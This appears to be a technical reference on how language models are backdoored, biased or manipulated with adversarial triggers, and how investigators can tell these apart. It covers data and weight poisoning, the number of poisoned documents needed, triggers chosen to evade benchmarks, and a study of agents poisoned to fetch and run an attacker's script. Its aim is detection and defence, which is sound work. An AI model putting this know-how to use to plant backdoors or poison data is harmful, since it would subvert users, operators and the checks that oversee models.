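# Backdoors, induced biases and adversarial triggers: how AI models are manipulated from within, and how to tell

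## How a language model computes, and what a trigger and a payload are

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Chatbots, coding assistants and the agents that run commands on people's computers all rely on this operation. Someone can make a model misbehave by typing a bad instruction into it, but there are less visible ways. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input meets a certain condition. An induced bias is a lasting slant that someone deliberately put into a model's answers about some topic or group. An adversarial trigger is an input string, found by search, that makes an unaltered model misbehave on many different inputs. Checking a model for these faults requires some knowledge of how it computes, because each check examines a different part of that process.

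### From text to the next token

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. SmolLM2-360M, a small open model used in the example below, has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). It stores a vector of 960 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and begins by looking up the vector of each token in the input.

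Those numbers are among the model's weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. SmolLM2-360M has about 360 million weights. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint, and it is most of what a person gets when they download a model. A checkpoint consists of very large tables of numbers, with no lines of logic to inspect.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. At each token's position there is one running vector (the research literature calls it the residual stream), and every layer adds two corrections to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

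$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the running vector after layer $\ell$. The layers add and do not overwrite, so a signal that enters at layer 3 can still be there at layer 30, unless something in between cancels it.

Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how much to take from each earlier token, blends what it takes, and adds the result to that token's running vector. In "What is the capital of Peru?", the vector at the question mark contains information about Peru only because attention moved it there.

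The feed-forward layer works inside one position at a time. It consists of neurons, 2,560 per layer in SmolLM2-360M. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, give the arithmetic for the design that most current models use:

$$\text{FF}(h) = \sum_{n} a_n(h)\, w_n$$

Here $a_n(h)$ is the activation of neuron $n$, a single number that depends on how the running vector lines up with the neuron's incoming weights, and $w_n$ is a fixed vector of outgoing weights. A large activation pushes the running vector in the direction of $w_n$, while an activation near zero adds almost nothing. A neuron therefore acts as a small conditional that adds a fixed pattern if the running vector matches its incoming weights. Ordinary knowledge uses the same mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, associates feed-forward layers with transforming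 features and recalling facts, and attention with routing information between tokens.

After the last layer, a matrix turns the running vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are the output distribution. The program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

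A language model predicts the next token from only the running vector at the last position. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the last position is the only one with access to the entire input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. A phrase at the start of a long prompt, such as a backdoor trigger, can change the next token only if attention carries information about it to the last position.

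### How training sets the weights, and who can reach them

A model's weights start out random, and training adjusts them in stages. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute released the data and checkpoints for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and other documents, during which the model only predicts the next token. The model is then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material, and after that on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text well but does not yet work well as an assistant.

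Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with good responses. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of responses, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own responses, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. For the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, the base stages took about 47 days and everything after them took about nine days.

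All of these stages adjust the same weights, and a behaviour planted early can survive the later ones. Attackers' access to the stages varies widely, though. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes control over training data from control over the model itself. An outsider can control some of the training data at most, while a supplier or an insider may control both the data and the model.

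An outsider can reach a model's training data through the web. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can only add documents to the pretraining data, up to 0.1% of it. This attacker does not know the model's design, the other data or the format in which the finished model will receive requests. Adding documents can be as simple as posting them online. NIST describes another method. Some datasets are published as lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy domains on the list and change what they serve.

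Hu and colleagues assume that outsiders can't tamper with the later stages of training, because companies usually curate that data privately. This is a reasonable default, but NIST notes that fine-tuning and human-feedback data may come from large numbers of people, and any of them could contribute bad examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which poisoning under 1% of the fine-tuning examples created a backdoor that worked almost every time.

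A supplier is anyone who provides a dataset, an add-on or a finished checkpoint. Zeng and colleagues observe that people often run a compressed, further-trained or merged copy of a checkpoint from a public hub rather than the original release, and whoever made the copy could have changed any of its weights. Suppliers lose control over what they provide once they hand it over. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) studies this kind of attacker, who poisons the model before reinforcement learning and then has no access to the data, the reward or the training loop.

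The insider works where the model is made or run. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, describe this attacker as having privileged access to data stores, model versions and deployment settings. Zeng and colleagues add an employee who can change the weights just before release, which is the most important case for weight checks.

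| Stage | Outsider | Supplier | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text that a crawl may collect | Datasets; the whole base checkpoint, if the developer starts from someone else's | Data stores and checkpoints |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Usually nothing, unless the public contributes examples | Example sets, add-ons, fine-tuned checkpoints | Data stores and checkpoints |
| Preference and reinforcement training | Usually nothing, unless the public contributes ratings | Comparison sets; any checkpoint that enters the stage | Data stores, reward settings and checkpoints |
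| After training | Text the model reads in use, but not its weights | Compressed or merged copies | The weights themselves, and the deployment settings |

### A backdoor as a conditional policy

Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the output and $p(y|x)$ for the probability that the model gives $y$ in response to $x$. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy:

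$$p(y|x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y|x) & \text{if the trigger } T \text{ is in } x \\ p_b(y|x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The baseline distribution $p_b$ describes the model's normal behaviour, and the target distribution $p_t$ describes the behaviour the attacker wants. The trigger $T$ is the word, phrase, topic or pattern in the input $x$ that switches on the attacker's behaviour, which is called the payload. A payload may be one fixed sentence, in which case $p_t$ puts nearly all its probability on that sentence, or a more general tendency, such as writing insecure code. A semantic trigger is defined by meaning. If the trigger is any question about one company, for example, "$T$ is in $x$" means that the input is about that company, whatever words it uses.

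The same weights compute both branches of the formula, so only the running vectors differ between a triggered and an untriggered run. Bullwinkel and colleagues found traces of the switch between branches in those vectors. In their backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to one another and the rest of the prompt attended little to them, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The output distribution also narrowed, drastically when the payload was a fixed sentence and less so when it was insecure code.

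Real backdoors are also less precise than the formula. When Bullwinkel and colleagues fed their models random fragments of the trigger, many still set off the payload. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time. The change from normal behavior to the payload is gradual, and was more gradual in some models than in others. This helps defenders somewhat, because an incomplete trigger may be enough to reveal the backdoor.

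### A worked example: capital cities

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) built a backdoor harmless enough to describe in full, apart from its trigger phrase. Khilar fine-tuned a small open model, such as SmolLM2-360M, to answer questions about capital cities. Many of the questions include a guess from the user. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, the model should answer Lima.

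In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put a short set phrase, the trigger, in front of the question and changed the answer to agree with the user's guess, right or wrong. Agreeing with the guess is the payload. Other examples had decoy phrases that shared part of the trigger's wording, but these examples kept the honest answer so that the model could not simply learn to agree after any odd opening. After training, the model answers the same question about Peru, with the same wrong guess, with "Lima" when the trigger is absent and "Quito" when it is present.

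The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the payload appears, and clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model answers correctly. Khilar measured each on 96 prompts and got an attack success rate near 1.00 and a clean accuracy of about 0.88, which is roughly what the accuracy would have been without the backdoor. An attacker needs a high attack success rate, but also needs clean accuracy to stay close to normal, because people would notice a backdoor that ruined the model's ordinary answers.

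These are small models on a synthetic task with one payload, and Khilar reports nothing above half a billion weights. The example shows clearly what a backdoor is, and says little about how common or how strong backdoors are in large commercial models. (Khilar's actual purpose was to recover part of the phrase from the weights alone, which is a matter for trigger recovery.)

Attack success rates from different studies are not always comparable, because they depend on how many tries the model gets. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in the pretraining data of models that operate a command line, and they counted a prompt as a success if the payload appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. They reason that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. By this measure, the attack on their largest model, with 4 billion weights, succeeded on 92.7%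 of prompts with one type of trigger and 10.5% with another. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the 10.5% rate would mean roughly one success in 290 attempts. That is still a serious fault in an agent that runs all day, but a tester who tried the trigger once or twice would probably miss it.

### Why an ordinary benchmark misses it

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. Let $q$ be the share of those questions that happen to contain the trigger, and let $A_b$ and $A_t$ be the model's accuracy without and with it. The score is then

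$$\text{score} = (1-q)\,A_b + q\,A_t$$

If the trigger is a rare phrase, $q$ is zero and the score is $A_b$, the accuracy of the normal branch. Even if one question in a thousand contained the trigger and the model got all of those wrong, the score would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

A tester is also very unlikely to find the trigger by chance. The trigger in Khilar's worked example is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 5.8 billion billion sequences of that length. Knowing the payload does not help much either. If a tester suspected that the model gives in to wrong guesses and wrote a whole test of questions containing them, the model would still mostly give correct answers, such as "Lima", because the questions would lack the trigger.

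Hu and colleagues measured this on models they had trained from scratch, with and without poison. At 4 billion weights, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks after pretraining and the unpoisoned model averaged 58.3%, so the benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. On ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned models produced the payload in 0.0% of samples.

The argument depends on $q$ being tiny. A broad test could include a semantic trigger on a common topic by accident, and someone reading the individual answers might then notice a pattern that doesn't show in the average.

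### How a backdoor differs from an instruction in the prompt

A much easier way to get a model to agree with wrong guesses is to tell it to. Developers usually place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of the user's text, and one sentence there could produce something close to the behaviour in Khilar's example. An attacker can try the same thing from outside by hiding an instruction in a web page or document that the model will read. This is called prompt injection. NIST explains that it works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel.

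Such an instruction can be hard to spot, and filters that look for particular words are fragile. But the instruction is in the text, so a defender who logs everything that enters the model can find and delete it, and the model will behave normally on the next run.

When a backdoor is triggered, the conversation log shows a question about Peru with an odd phrase in front of it, but no instruction to agree with anyone. Zeng and colleagues draw the same contrast, noting that when the unwanted behaviour is in the weights, harmless content can set it off without containing any instruction to filter. Even ordinary text can be a trigger. Of the triggers that Hu and colleagues tested, the one that reached 92.7% was a family of ordinary file paths, of the sort a user's own request would contain.

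## Deciding which kind of manipulation is present

Someone who suspects that a model has been manipulated usually starts from a symptom, such as a wrong answer, a slanted summary or a command that nobody asked for. A backdoor, an induced bias or an adversarial trigger could cause any of these, but each needs a different check and implicates different people. An investigator can narrow down the cause by asking whether someone altered the model, whether the misbehaviour occurs only under a certain condition, and who supplies that condition.

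### Ruling out the rest of the system

An investigator should first test the model by itself. Operators often give a deployed model documents to search while it answers, and an attacker can plant text in them. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a catalogue from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists this as "knowledge poisoning". Planted text about one company may slant the system's answers about that company, much as an induced bias would, even though nobody has changed the weights. The investigator can tell the two apart by removing the documents and asking again. The same test catches a prompt injection hidden in those documents.

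Model files can also contain ordinary malware. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a top-ten list of risks from the software-security organisation OWASP, warns of files that run harmful code as soon as someone loads the model. Testing the model's answers may not reveal this code, because it runs outside the model's own computation, so the investigator should scan the file.

### The three questions

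The first question is whether someone changed the model through its training data, its weights or its architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections). If nobody did, and a strange string still makes the model misbehave on many different requests, the string is an adversarial trigger.

An investigator with a trusted reference model can try the string on both models. If it works on both, it probably exploits something that both learned in ordinary training. If it works only on the suspect model, a backdoor is more likely. Neither result is conclusive, because two models trained on the same poisoned web pages could share a backdoor, and an adversarial trigger found on one model may fail on another. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), does note that such triggers can transfer between models.

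If someone did alter the model, the next question is whether it misbehaves only under a particular condition. Khilar's capital-cities model accepts wrong guesses only after a set phrase, so it has a backdoor. An induced bias needs no set phrase, so a user who raises the affected topic in any wording may get a slanted answer. Altering a model can also make it worse at everything, which NIST calls availability poisoning. NIST notes that standard performance measures usually reveal this, so it needs no special procedure here.

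The last question applies only to backdoors. An attacker may have to put the trigger into the input, or may choose a trigger that ordinary users will type unknowingly.

| Kind | Did someone alter the model? | What sets it off | What it subverts | What stays intact | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial trigger | No | A string that an attacker found by search | The model's response to unusual input | Training data, weights and ordinary answers | The provider, if the string bypasses its safeguards; anyone who relies on the output |
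| Backdoor, attacker supplies the trigger | Yes | A phrase or pattern that the attacker inserts | The link between the trigger and the output | Clean accuracy | Mostly the provider or operator |
| Backdoor, user supplies the trigger | Yes | A common word, topic or file path | Answers or actions on some ordinary requests | Everything else the model does | Mostly the user |
| Induced bias | Yes | Nothing beyond the topic itself | The balance of answers about a topic or group | Fluency, and accuracy on other topics | Users, and the people or companies described |

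### Who supplies the trigger

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on detecting backdoors while a model is running, distinguishes two kinds of backdoor. In attacks "triggered by attacker", the attacker aims to damage the provider's reputation or make an agent do something harmful, and the victim is the provider. In attacks "triggered by user", the trigger is a common word, such as a politician's name, and the payload is propaganda or misinformation. The victims are the users, and the attacker may be the provider.

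Knowing who supplies the trigger is not always enough to identify the victim. Users would supply the file paths that set off Hu and colleagues' backdoor, but the payload was a command in an agent, so the harm could fall on the machine's owner, who may be the user, an employer or a cloud provider. It is safer to identify the supplier of the trigger and the victim separately.

Knowing who supplies the trigger helps an investigator choose tests and interpret logs. A broad test has some chance of including a trigger that users supply, because it has to be fairly common or it would seldom fire, whereas an attacker who supplies the trigger can make it as rare as they like. If users supply the trigger, the logs will contain only ordinary questions from innocent people, but if the attacker supplies it, an investigator may be able to trace where the triggering text came from.

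Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, describe the same distinction mathematically. They write the trigger as a function $\mathcal{T}$ that turns an input $x$ into a triggered input $\mathcal{T}(x)$. For a set phrase, $\mathcal{T}$ might insert the phrase at the start. But an attacker can also use the identity function,

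$$\mathcal{T}(x) = x$$

which changes nothing. The attacker then relies on certain inputs, such as all questions about political issues, arriving on their own. The function can differ between training and use, so an attacker may modify the training examples and later leave users' inputs alone.

### How official and scholarly schemes sort the same attacks

Several organisations have published their own classifications, which can differ in what they call an attack and in which attacks a given name covers. An investigator reading an incident report therefore needs to know which classification its writer used.

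NIST divides poisoning into four classes. Availability poisoning degrades the whole model, targeted poisoning changes its output on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning adds a trigger. The fourth class, model poisoning, is defined by the attacker's method (modifying the model directly) rather than by the attack's effect. NIST acknowledges that model poisoning can produce either a targeted attack or a backdoor, so one attack can belong to two classes.

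NIST also puts trigger words in two different classes. For generative models, it calls a planted word that unlocks forbidden answers an example of a backdoor, and a planted word that spoils the model's summaries when it appears in users' queries an example of targeted poisoning. Both are backdoors by the definition used here. NIST does not explain the split, but its treatment of predictive models (those that assign labels or numbers) suggests a reason. Among attacks on predictive models, only backdoors require control of both the training data and the inputs the model receives in use, and an attacker who waits for users to type a word controls only the training data.

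AISI Japan sorts attacks into 12 types by whether they mainly target training, the model, its input or its output. It has no separate type for backdoors. It places *Backdooring Bias into Stable Diffusion Models* under data poisoning, and work on backdoors built into a model's architecture under model poisoning, whereas NIST discusses such architectural attacks under backdoor poisoning. Sorting by target is a reasonable way to organise defences, since it shows what to protect, but it can put two attacks with the same symptoms into different types.

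OWASP's top-ten entry instead puts backdoors, biases and other planted weaknesses into one class. A separate OWASP scheme, the AI Exchange, divides poisoning by where and when it happens: poisoned data, tampering in the development environment, a poisoned model from a supplier, and tampering with a model already in use.

The term "model manipulation" is especially confusing because sources define it differently. *Model Manipulation*, part of the *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* from the US research organisation RAND (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), uses it for altering, replacing or stealing a trained model, although theft does not change how the model behaves. RAND rates the difficulty as moderate and the consequences as high, and lists routes that include insiders, stolen credentials and tampered packaging. AISI Japan uses a similar term, "post-training model manipulation",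 for further training or pruning that removes a model's safeguards or makes it leak its training data.

*A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), also written for RAND, sorts the weaknesses that attacks exploit into 31 classes. This classification is probably more useful to someone designing a system than to someone with a misbehaving model.

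Fendley and colleagues reviewed only attacks on the training of language models, and they group this research along four dimensions: concept poisons, stealthy poisons, persistent poisons and poisons for unique tasks. These dimensions work poorly for diagnosis because they describe properties that can overlap. A single attack could be stealthy, persistent and triggered by a concept. The review's four specifications are more useful because they cover which inputs the attacker chose, what the trigger does to them, what the model then does, and how the attack reaches the victim. A trigger can be "concrete", such as an inserted word, or a "meta-trigger", which is close to what this reference calls a semantic trigger.

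The table below classifies attacks using the definitions in four of these schemes. Where a scheme does not name the exact attack, the attack's placement is based on the scheme's wording.

| Attack | NIST | AISI Japan | OWASP top ten | Fendley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data make a rare phrase unlock forbidden answers | Backdoor poisoning | Data poisoning | Data and model poisoning | Data poisoning, concrete trigger |
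| Poisoned data make a common word in users' queries spoil the answer | Targeted poisoning | Data poisoning | Data and model poisoning | Data poisoning, identity trigger in use |
| Poisoned data slant all answers on one topic | Targeted poisoning | Data poisoning | Data and model poisoning | Data poisoning, identity trigger |
| An attacker retrains a finished model to obey a trigger | Model poisoning | Model poisoning | Data and model poisoning | Model poisoning |
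| A search finds a string that makes an unaltered model misbehave | Direct prompting attack | Evasion or prompt injection | Prompt injection | Outside the review |

### Whether adversarial triggers belong in this group

The last row is the most disputed part of the taxonomy. NIST separates attacks on training from attacks on a finished model. The second group includes evasion, in which someone modifies an input so that a predictive model gets it wrong. For generative models, NIST puts universal adversarial triggers among direct prompting attacks, alongside role-play and other hand-written ways around a model's safeguards. AISI Japan lists one 2019 paper on universal triggers under both evasion, where the result is a malfunction, and prompt injection, where the result is a bypassed safeguard.

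There are good reasons to follow NIST's approach. With an adversarial trigger, nobody has tampered with the model, so there is no poisoned dataset to find and no dishonest supplier to pursue. Anyone who can send the model text might carry out the attack, and the defences focus on the model's input and how well it resists attack.

Adversarial triggers are included here because, in a log, they look the same as a backdoor trigger that an attacker supplied. In both cases, an odd string appears and the model then misbehaves. A role-play prompt works through what it says, so a person reading the log can see what it asks for. An adversarial trigger typically contains no readable instruction, and works because the model's learned weights happen to turn those particular tokens into the wrong output. NIST also cites research showing that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features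 of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. An investigator who excluded adversarial triggers at the start would be assuming part of the answer to the first question, which is what kind of manipulation is present.

However, unreadability is an unreliable sign. NIST notes that attackers can constrain the search to strings with low perplexity, which a language model finds unsurprising, and such a string may read almost like a normal sentence. Rewording the text is a rough test, because an instruction should still work after a paraphrase, while a string that depends on its exact tokens probably won't. A semantic trigger would also survive rewording, but it should fail on a clean reference model, where an instruction may well succeed.

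On balance, it makes sense to investigate adversarial triggers together with backdoors but to distinguish them when assigning responsibility. A trigger string that works on an unaltered model is not evidence of wrongdoing by the people who supplied the model's data or weights.

### Four cases

**A sticker on a stop sign, with a tampered network.** Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, studied a customer who pays someone else to train an image classifier. The customer accepts the network only if its accuracy on a private set of images reaches a target $a^*$. A dishonest trainer therefore has two goals:

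$$\text{accuracy}(F_{\text{adv}}) \ge a^* \qquad\text{and}\qquad F_{\text{adv}}(x) \ne F_{\text{honest}}(x) \ \text{ if } x \text{ contains the trigger}$$

Here $F_{\text{adv}}$ is the network the customer receives and $F_{\text{honest}}$ is the one an honest trainer would have delivered. In the main experiment, the network classified US traffic signs and the trigger was a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. The network classified stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point. After the researchers retrained it on Swedish signs, the sticker still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average.

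This is a backdoor, and the attacker supplies the trigger by sticking it on the sign. It is harder to say whether it is data poisoning or model poisoning. Gu and colleagues planted the backdoor by adding altered images to the training set, but the customer receives only the finished network and has no training data to inspect. Fendley and colleagues cite the paper as an example of poisoning in the strict sense, where the victim trains the model, although in the scenario Gu and colleagues describe, the attacker trains it.

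A sticker that makes a network misclassify a stop sign may be triggering a backdoor or fooling a network that nobody altered, and a photograph of the sign might not reveal which. In the backdoor attack that Gu and colleagues describe, the attacker can choose any sticker, including an inconspicuous one, because the network will learn it. They contrast this with another group's attack, which left the network alone and searched for sticker patterns that would fool it. Such a sticker is the image equivalent of an adversarial trigger, and Gu and colleagues regard inputs of this kind as bugs in models that are not malicious. They expect backdoors to outlast any cure for adversarial inputs, because neural networks are meant to recognise features and treat them specially.

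Suppose someone has altered a model so that it praises one company whenever a user asks about that company, and behaves normally otherwise. This is not an adversarial trigger, because the model itself was altered. But the bias looks like a backdoor with a semantic trigger, because it appears only when the question is about that company.

A workable way to tell an induced bias from a backdoor is to compare the behavior with the topic that triggers it. If a model praises a company whenever it is asked about that company, the slant concerns the topic itself and needs no other trigger, so it is an induced bias. If questions about the company make the model write insecure code, the behavior is unrelated to the topic, so it is a backdoor. It is also a backdoor if the praise appears only when the question contains a certain phrase. This rule fits the available checks, since a tester can measure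 an induced bias by asking about the topic and comparing the answers with those on similar topics, without having to find a hidden phrase. The rule works less well for narrow topics, because a bias about one obscure company is nearly as hard to find by chance as a rare phrase.

The closest match in NIST's scheme is subpopulation poisoning, a form of targeted poisoning that affects every input sharing certain features. It needs few poisoned examples, though the number grows with the size of the group. NIST cites an impossibility result for defences against it, which suggests that this kind of attack is not easy to prevent even though it has no secret trigger.

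**A trigger can be built from neurons the model already has.** In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) began as if they were looking for an adversarial trigger. They took a published network, without its training data, and searched for a small pattern that strongly activated one of its neurons. Then they retrained the later layers so that this neuron led to the output they wanted, using reconstructed inputs to preserve the network's normal behaviour. The attack, now usually called TrojNN, took minutes to hours.

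They tested it on five networks: one each for recognising faces, speech, age and the attitude of a sentence, and one for driving. When the trigger was present, the altered networks gave the output the attackers had chosen about 97% of the time. Errors on normal test inputs rose by 2.35 percentage points on average.

Two comparisons by Liu and colleagues help to classify the attack. When they searched for a pattern that would produce the target output directly, without using the inner neuron or retraining the model, the results were very poor. The attack therefore depended on altering the model, which makes it a backdoor. Retraining also worked badly when they used an arbitrary logo as the trigger, because the logo affected many neurons slightly and the changes needed to amplify those effects disturbed normal behaviour. The attack therefore also depended on the model's existing neurons. An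 investigator comparing the altered network with the original might see the same neuron respond to the trigger in both, but only the altered network would turn that response into the attacker's output.

### Bias that nobody intended

Models also pick up biases from their data without anyone planning it. NIST excludes such flaws from its taxonomy, which covers only deliberate attacks. OWASP's entry on poisoning is broader. It includes the risk that unverified data will bias outputs, and one of its scenarios has an attacker biasing outputs through prompt injection, which does not alter the model. Combining these is sensible for a company that wants to prevent bad answers, but it is a problem for an investigator because "poisoning" implies that someone did it deliberately.

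A model's answers alone cannot show whether its bias was intended. A model that favours one company may have been trained on planted reviews, or on genuine reviews from people who liked the company's products. If a reference model trained on similar data has the same slant, the model more likely inherited it from the data, although someone could have poisoned the data they share. If the slant appears between two checkpoints, the investigator can focus on what happened between them, but the cause could still be a careless choice of data. To call the bias induced, the investigator needs evidence of purpose, such as examples written to produce the slant or a record of someone changing the weights. Without such evidence, the investigator should report that the model is biased and the cause is unknown.

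## Checking training data for planted backdoors

An investigator who suspects that someone altered a model through its training data can read all of the data if it is only a few thousand fine-tuning examples. A pretraining corpus is far too large for that, and the poison may be a few hundred documents among many millions. To search the corpus sensibly, the investigator needs some idea of how much poison an attack requires and what it looks like.

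### Why a few examples are enough

Training adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable. Suppose a phrase appears in $n$ poisoned documents, where the payload always follows it, and in $m$ clean documents, where ordinary text follows it. If the model gives the payload a probability of $p$ after this phrase, these documents add

$$L(p) = -\,n\log p \;-\; m\log(1-p)$$

to the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces. The loss is lowest at

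$$p = \frac{n}{n+m}$$

This result does not depend on the size of the rest of the corpus, because even a billion documents without the phrase would not train the model to change what it predicts after the phrase. If no clean document contains the phrase, $m$ is zero and the best value of $p$ is 1, however small $n$ is. The clean documents also keep the model's other answers normal, so the attacker gets high clean accuracy without extra effort.

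In practice, training moves the weights in small steps, so the model must be trained on the poisoned examples enough times to get near the best value of $p$. The same weights also produce all of the model's other behavior, and clean training can weaken what the model learned from the poison. But the formula explains why attackers like rare phrases. With 250 poisoned documents and 750 clean ones that contain the same phrase, the best value of $p$ is only 25%.

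### What the poisoned examples look like

In changed-label poisoning, the attacker pairs an input with a wrong answer. (The name comes from image classification, where each training picture has a label.) Khilar's capital-cities examples are of this kind, since anyone who knows that Lima is the capital of Peru can see that "Quito" is wrong. In clean-label poisoning, as Fendley and colleagues define it, a human labeller would agree with the label on every example the attacker modified.

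An attacker can plant a backdoor with correctly labeled examples, which is called a clean-label attack. For example, a company might train a malware detector on files from the public, using labels from antivirus software. An attacker submits many harmless files that share a distinctive pattern, and the antivirus software correctly labels them harmless. The detector may learn to treat the pattern as a sign that a file is harmless, and then let through malware that contains it. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks that use false labels, but they are more realistic because the attacker doesn't have to control the labels.

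Checking who wrote the labels is not enough, because an attacker who never edits them can still cause a trusted source to get them wrong. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues describe "label spoofing", in which attackers add small malicious patterns to harmless files so that antivirus engines flag them.

The choice of trigger also affects how easy the poisoned data is to spot. A model can easily learn a rare string as a trigger because clean data rarely contains it and so rarely contradicts the poisoned examples, but a search for odd strings may find it. An ordinary string, such as a type of file path, looks normal in both the training data and users' requests. However, clean documents may also contain it and contradict the poisoned examples.

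### How many documents an attack needs

Researchers used to describe poisoning by the percentage of training data an attacker controls, which suggested that larger models, which train on more data, would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, and the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount as well. The largest models saw 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest.

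The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. The trigger was meant to make the models produce gibberish, which is easy to measure in a base model that cannot yet follow instructions. Each model continued 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and the researchers compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

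250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the model with 13 billion weights and 0.0035% for the smallest model, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which makes a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

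These results are strong evidence that more clean data does not dilute a simple backdoor, but they do not show that 250 documents can plant any backdoor in a finished assistant. The payloads tested, gibberish and a change of language, were simple, and the researchers did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic later training.

### A backdoor that reaches a working agent

Hu and colleagues addressed both of those gaps. Their payload was an action, a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can change what the script does at any time without modifying the model again. The researchers also put the poisoned models through clean post-training before the final test.

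The models used the design of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion weights. The researchers trained each one from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, of which 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, was poison. Poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens in the lower-dose runs, and at that length 100 million tokens is roughly half a million documents. The researchers then turned each model into a command-line agent with supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, all on clean data.

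The table gives average success rates after all the training, with the range over three training runs in brackets.

| Model size | Ordinary file paths: any of 32 attempts | Ordinary file paths: single attempt | Rare string: any of 32 attempts | Rare string: single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
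| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

The 92.7% figure allows 32 attempts at each prompt. If every attempt on every prompt had the same chance $p$ of success, then

$$1-(1-p)^{32} = 0.927 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.08$$

The average chance per attempt is at least roughly 8%. It must be higher if some prompts work better than others, because extra attempts add little on a prompt that nearly always succeeds. The measured rate was 50.9%, so a 4-billion-weight agent that encountered the trigger once ran the attacker's command about half the time. For the rare string, the measured rate was 1.8%, about five times what equal chances would imply. A tester who knew the trigger would find the ordinary-string backdoor within a few tries, but might need a hundred or more to find the rare-string one.

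Two models with 1.7 billion weights and the same proportion of poison could differ by almost 60 percentage points purely because of chance in training. The upward trend with size is clear for file paths, but the individual averages are rough because each setting had only three runs.

The poison caused the behaviour, since models trained on the same corpus without it never produced the payload, even with a trigger in the prompt. The backdoor also generalised to file paths that appeared nowhere in the poison, which worked about as well as those that did (92.0% against 92.2% for the largest model after fine-tuning). Searching the data for the exact path in a suspicious request might therefore find nothing.

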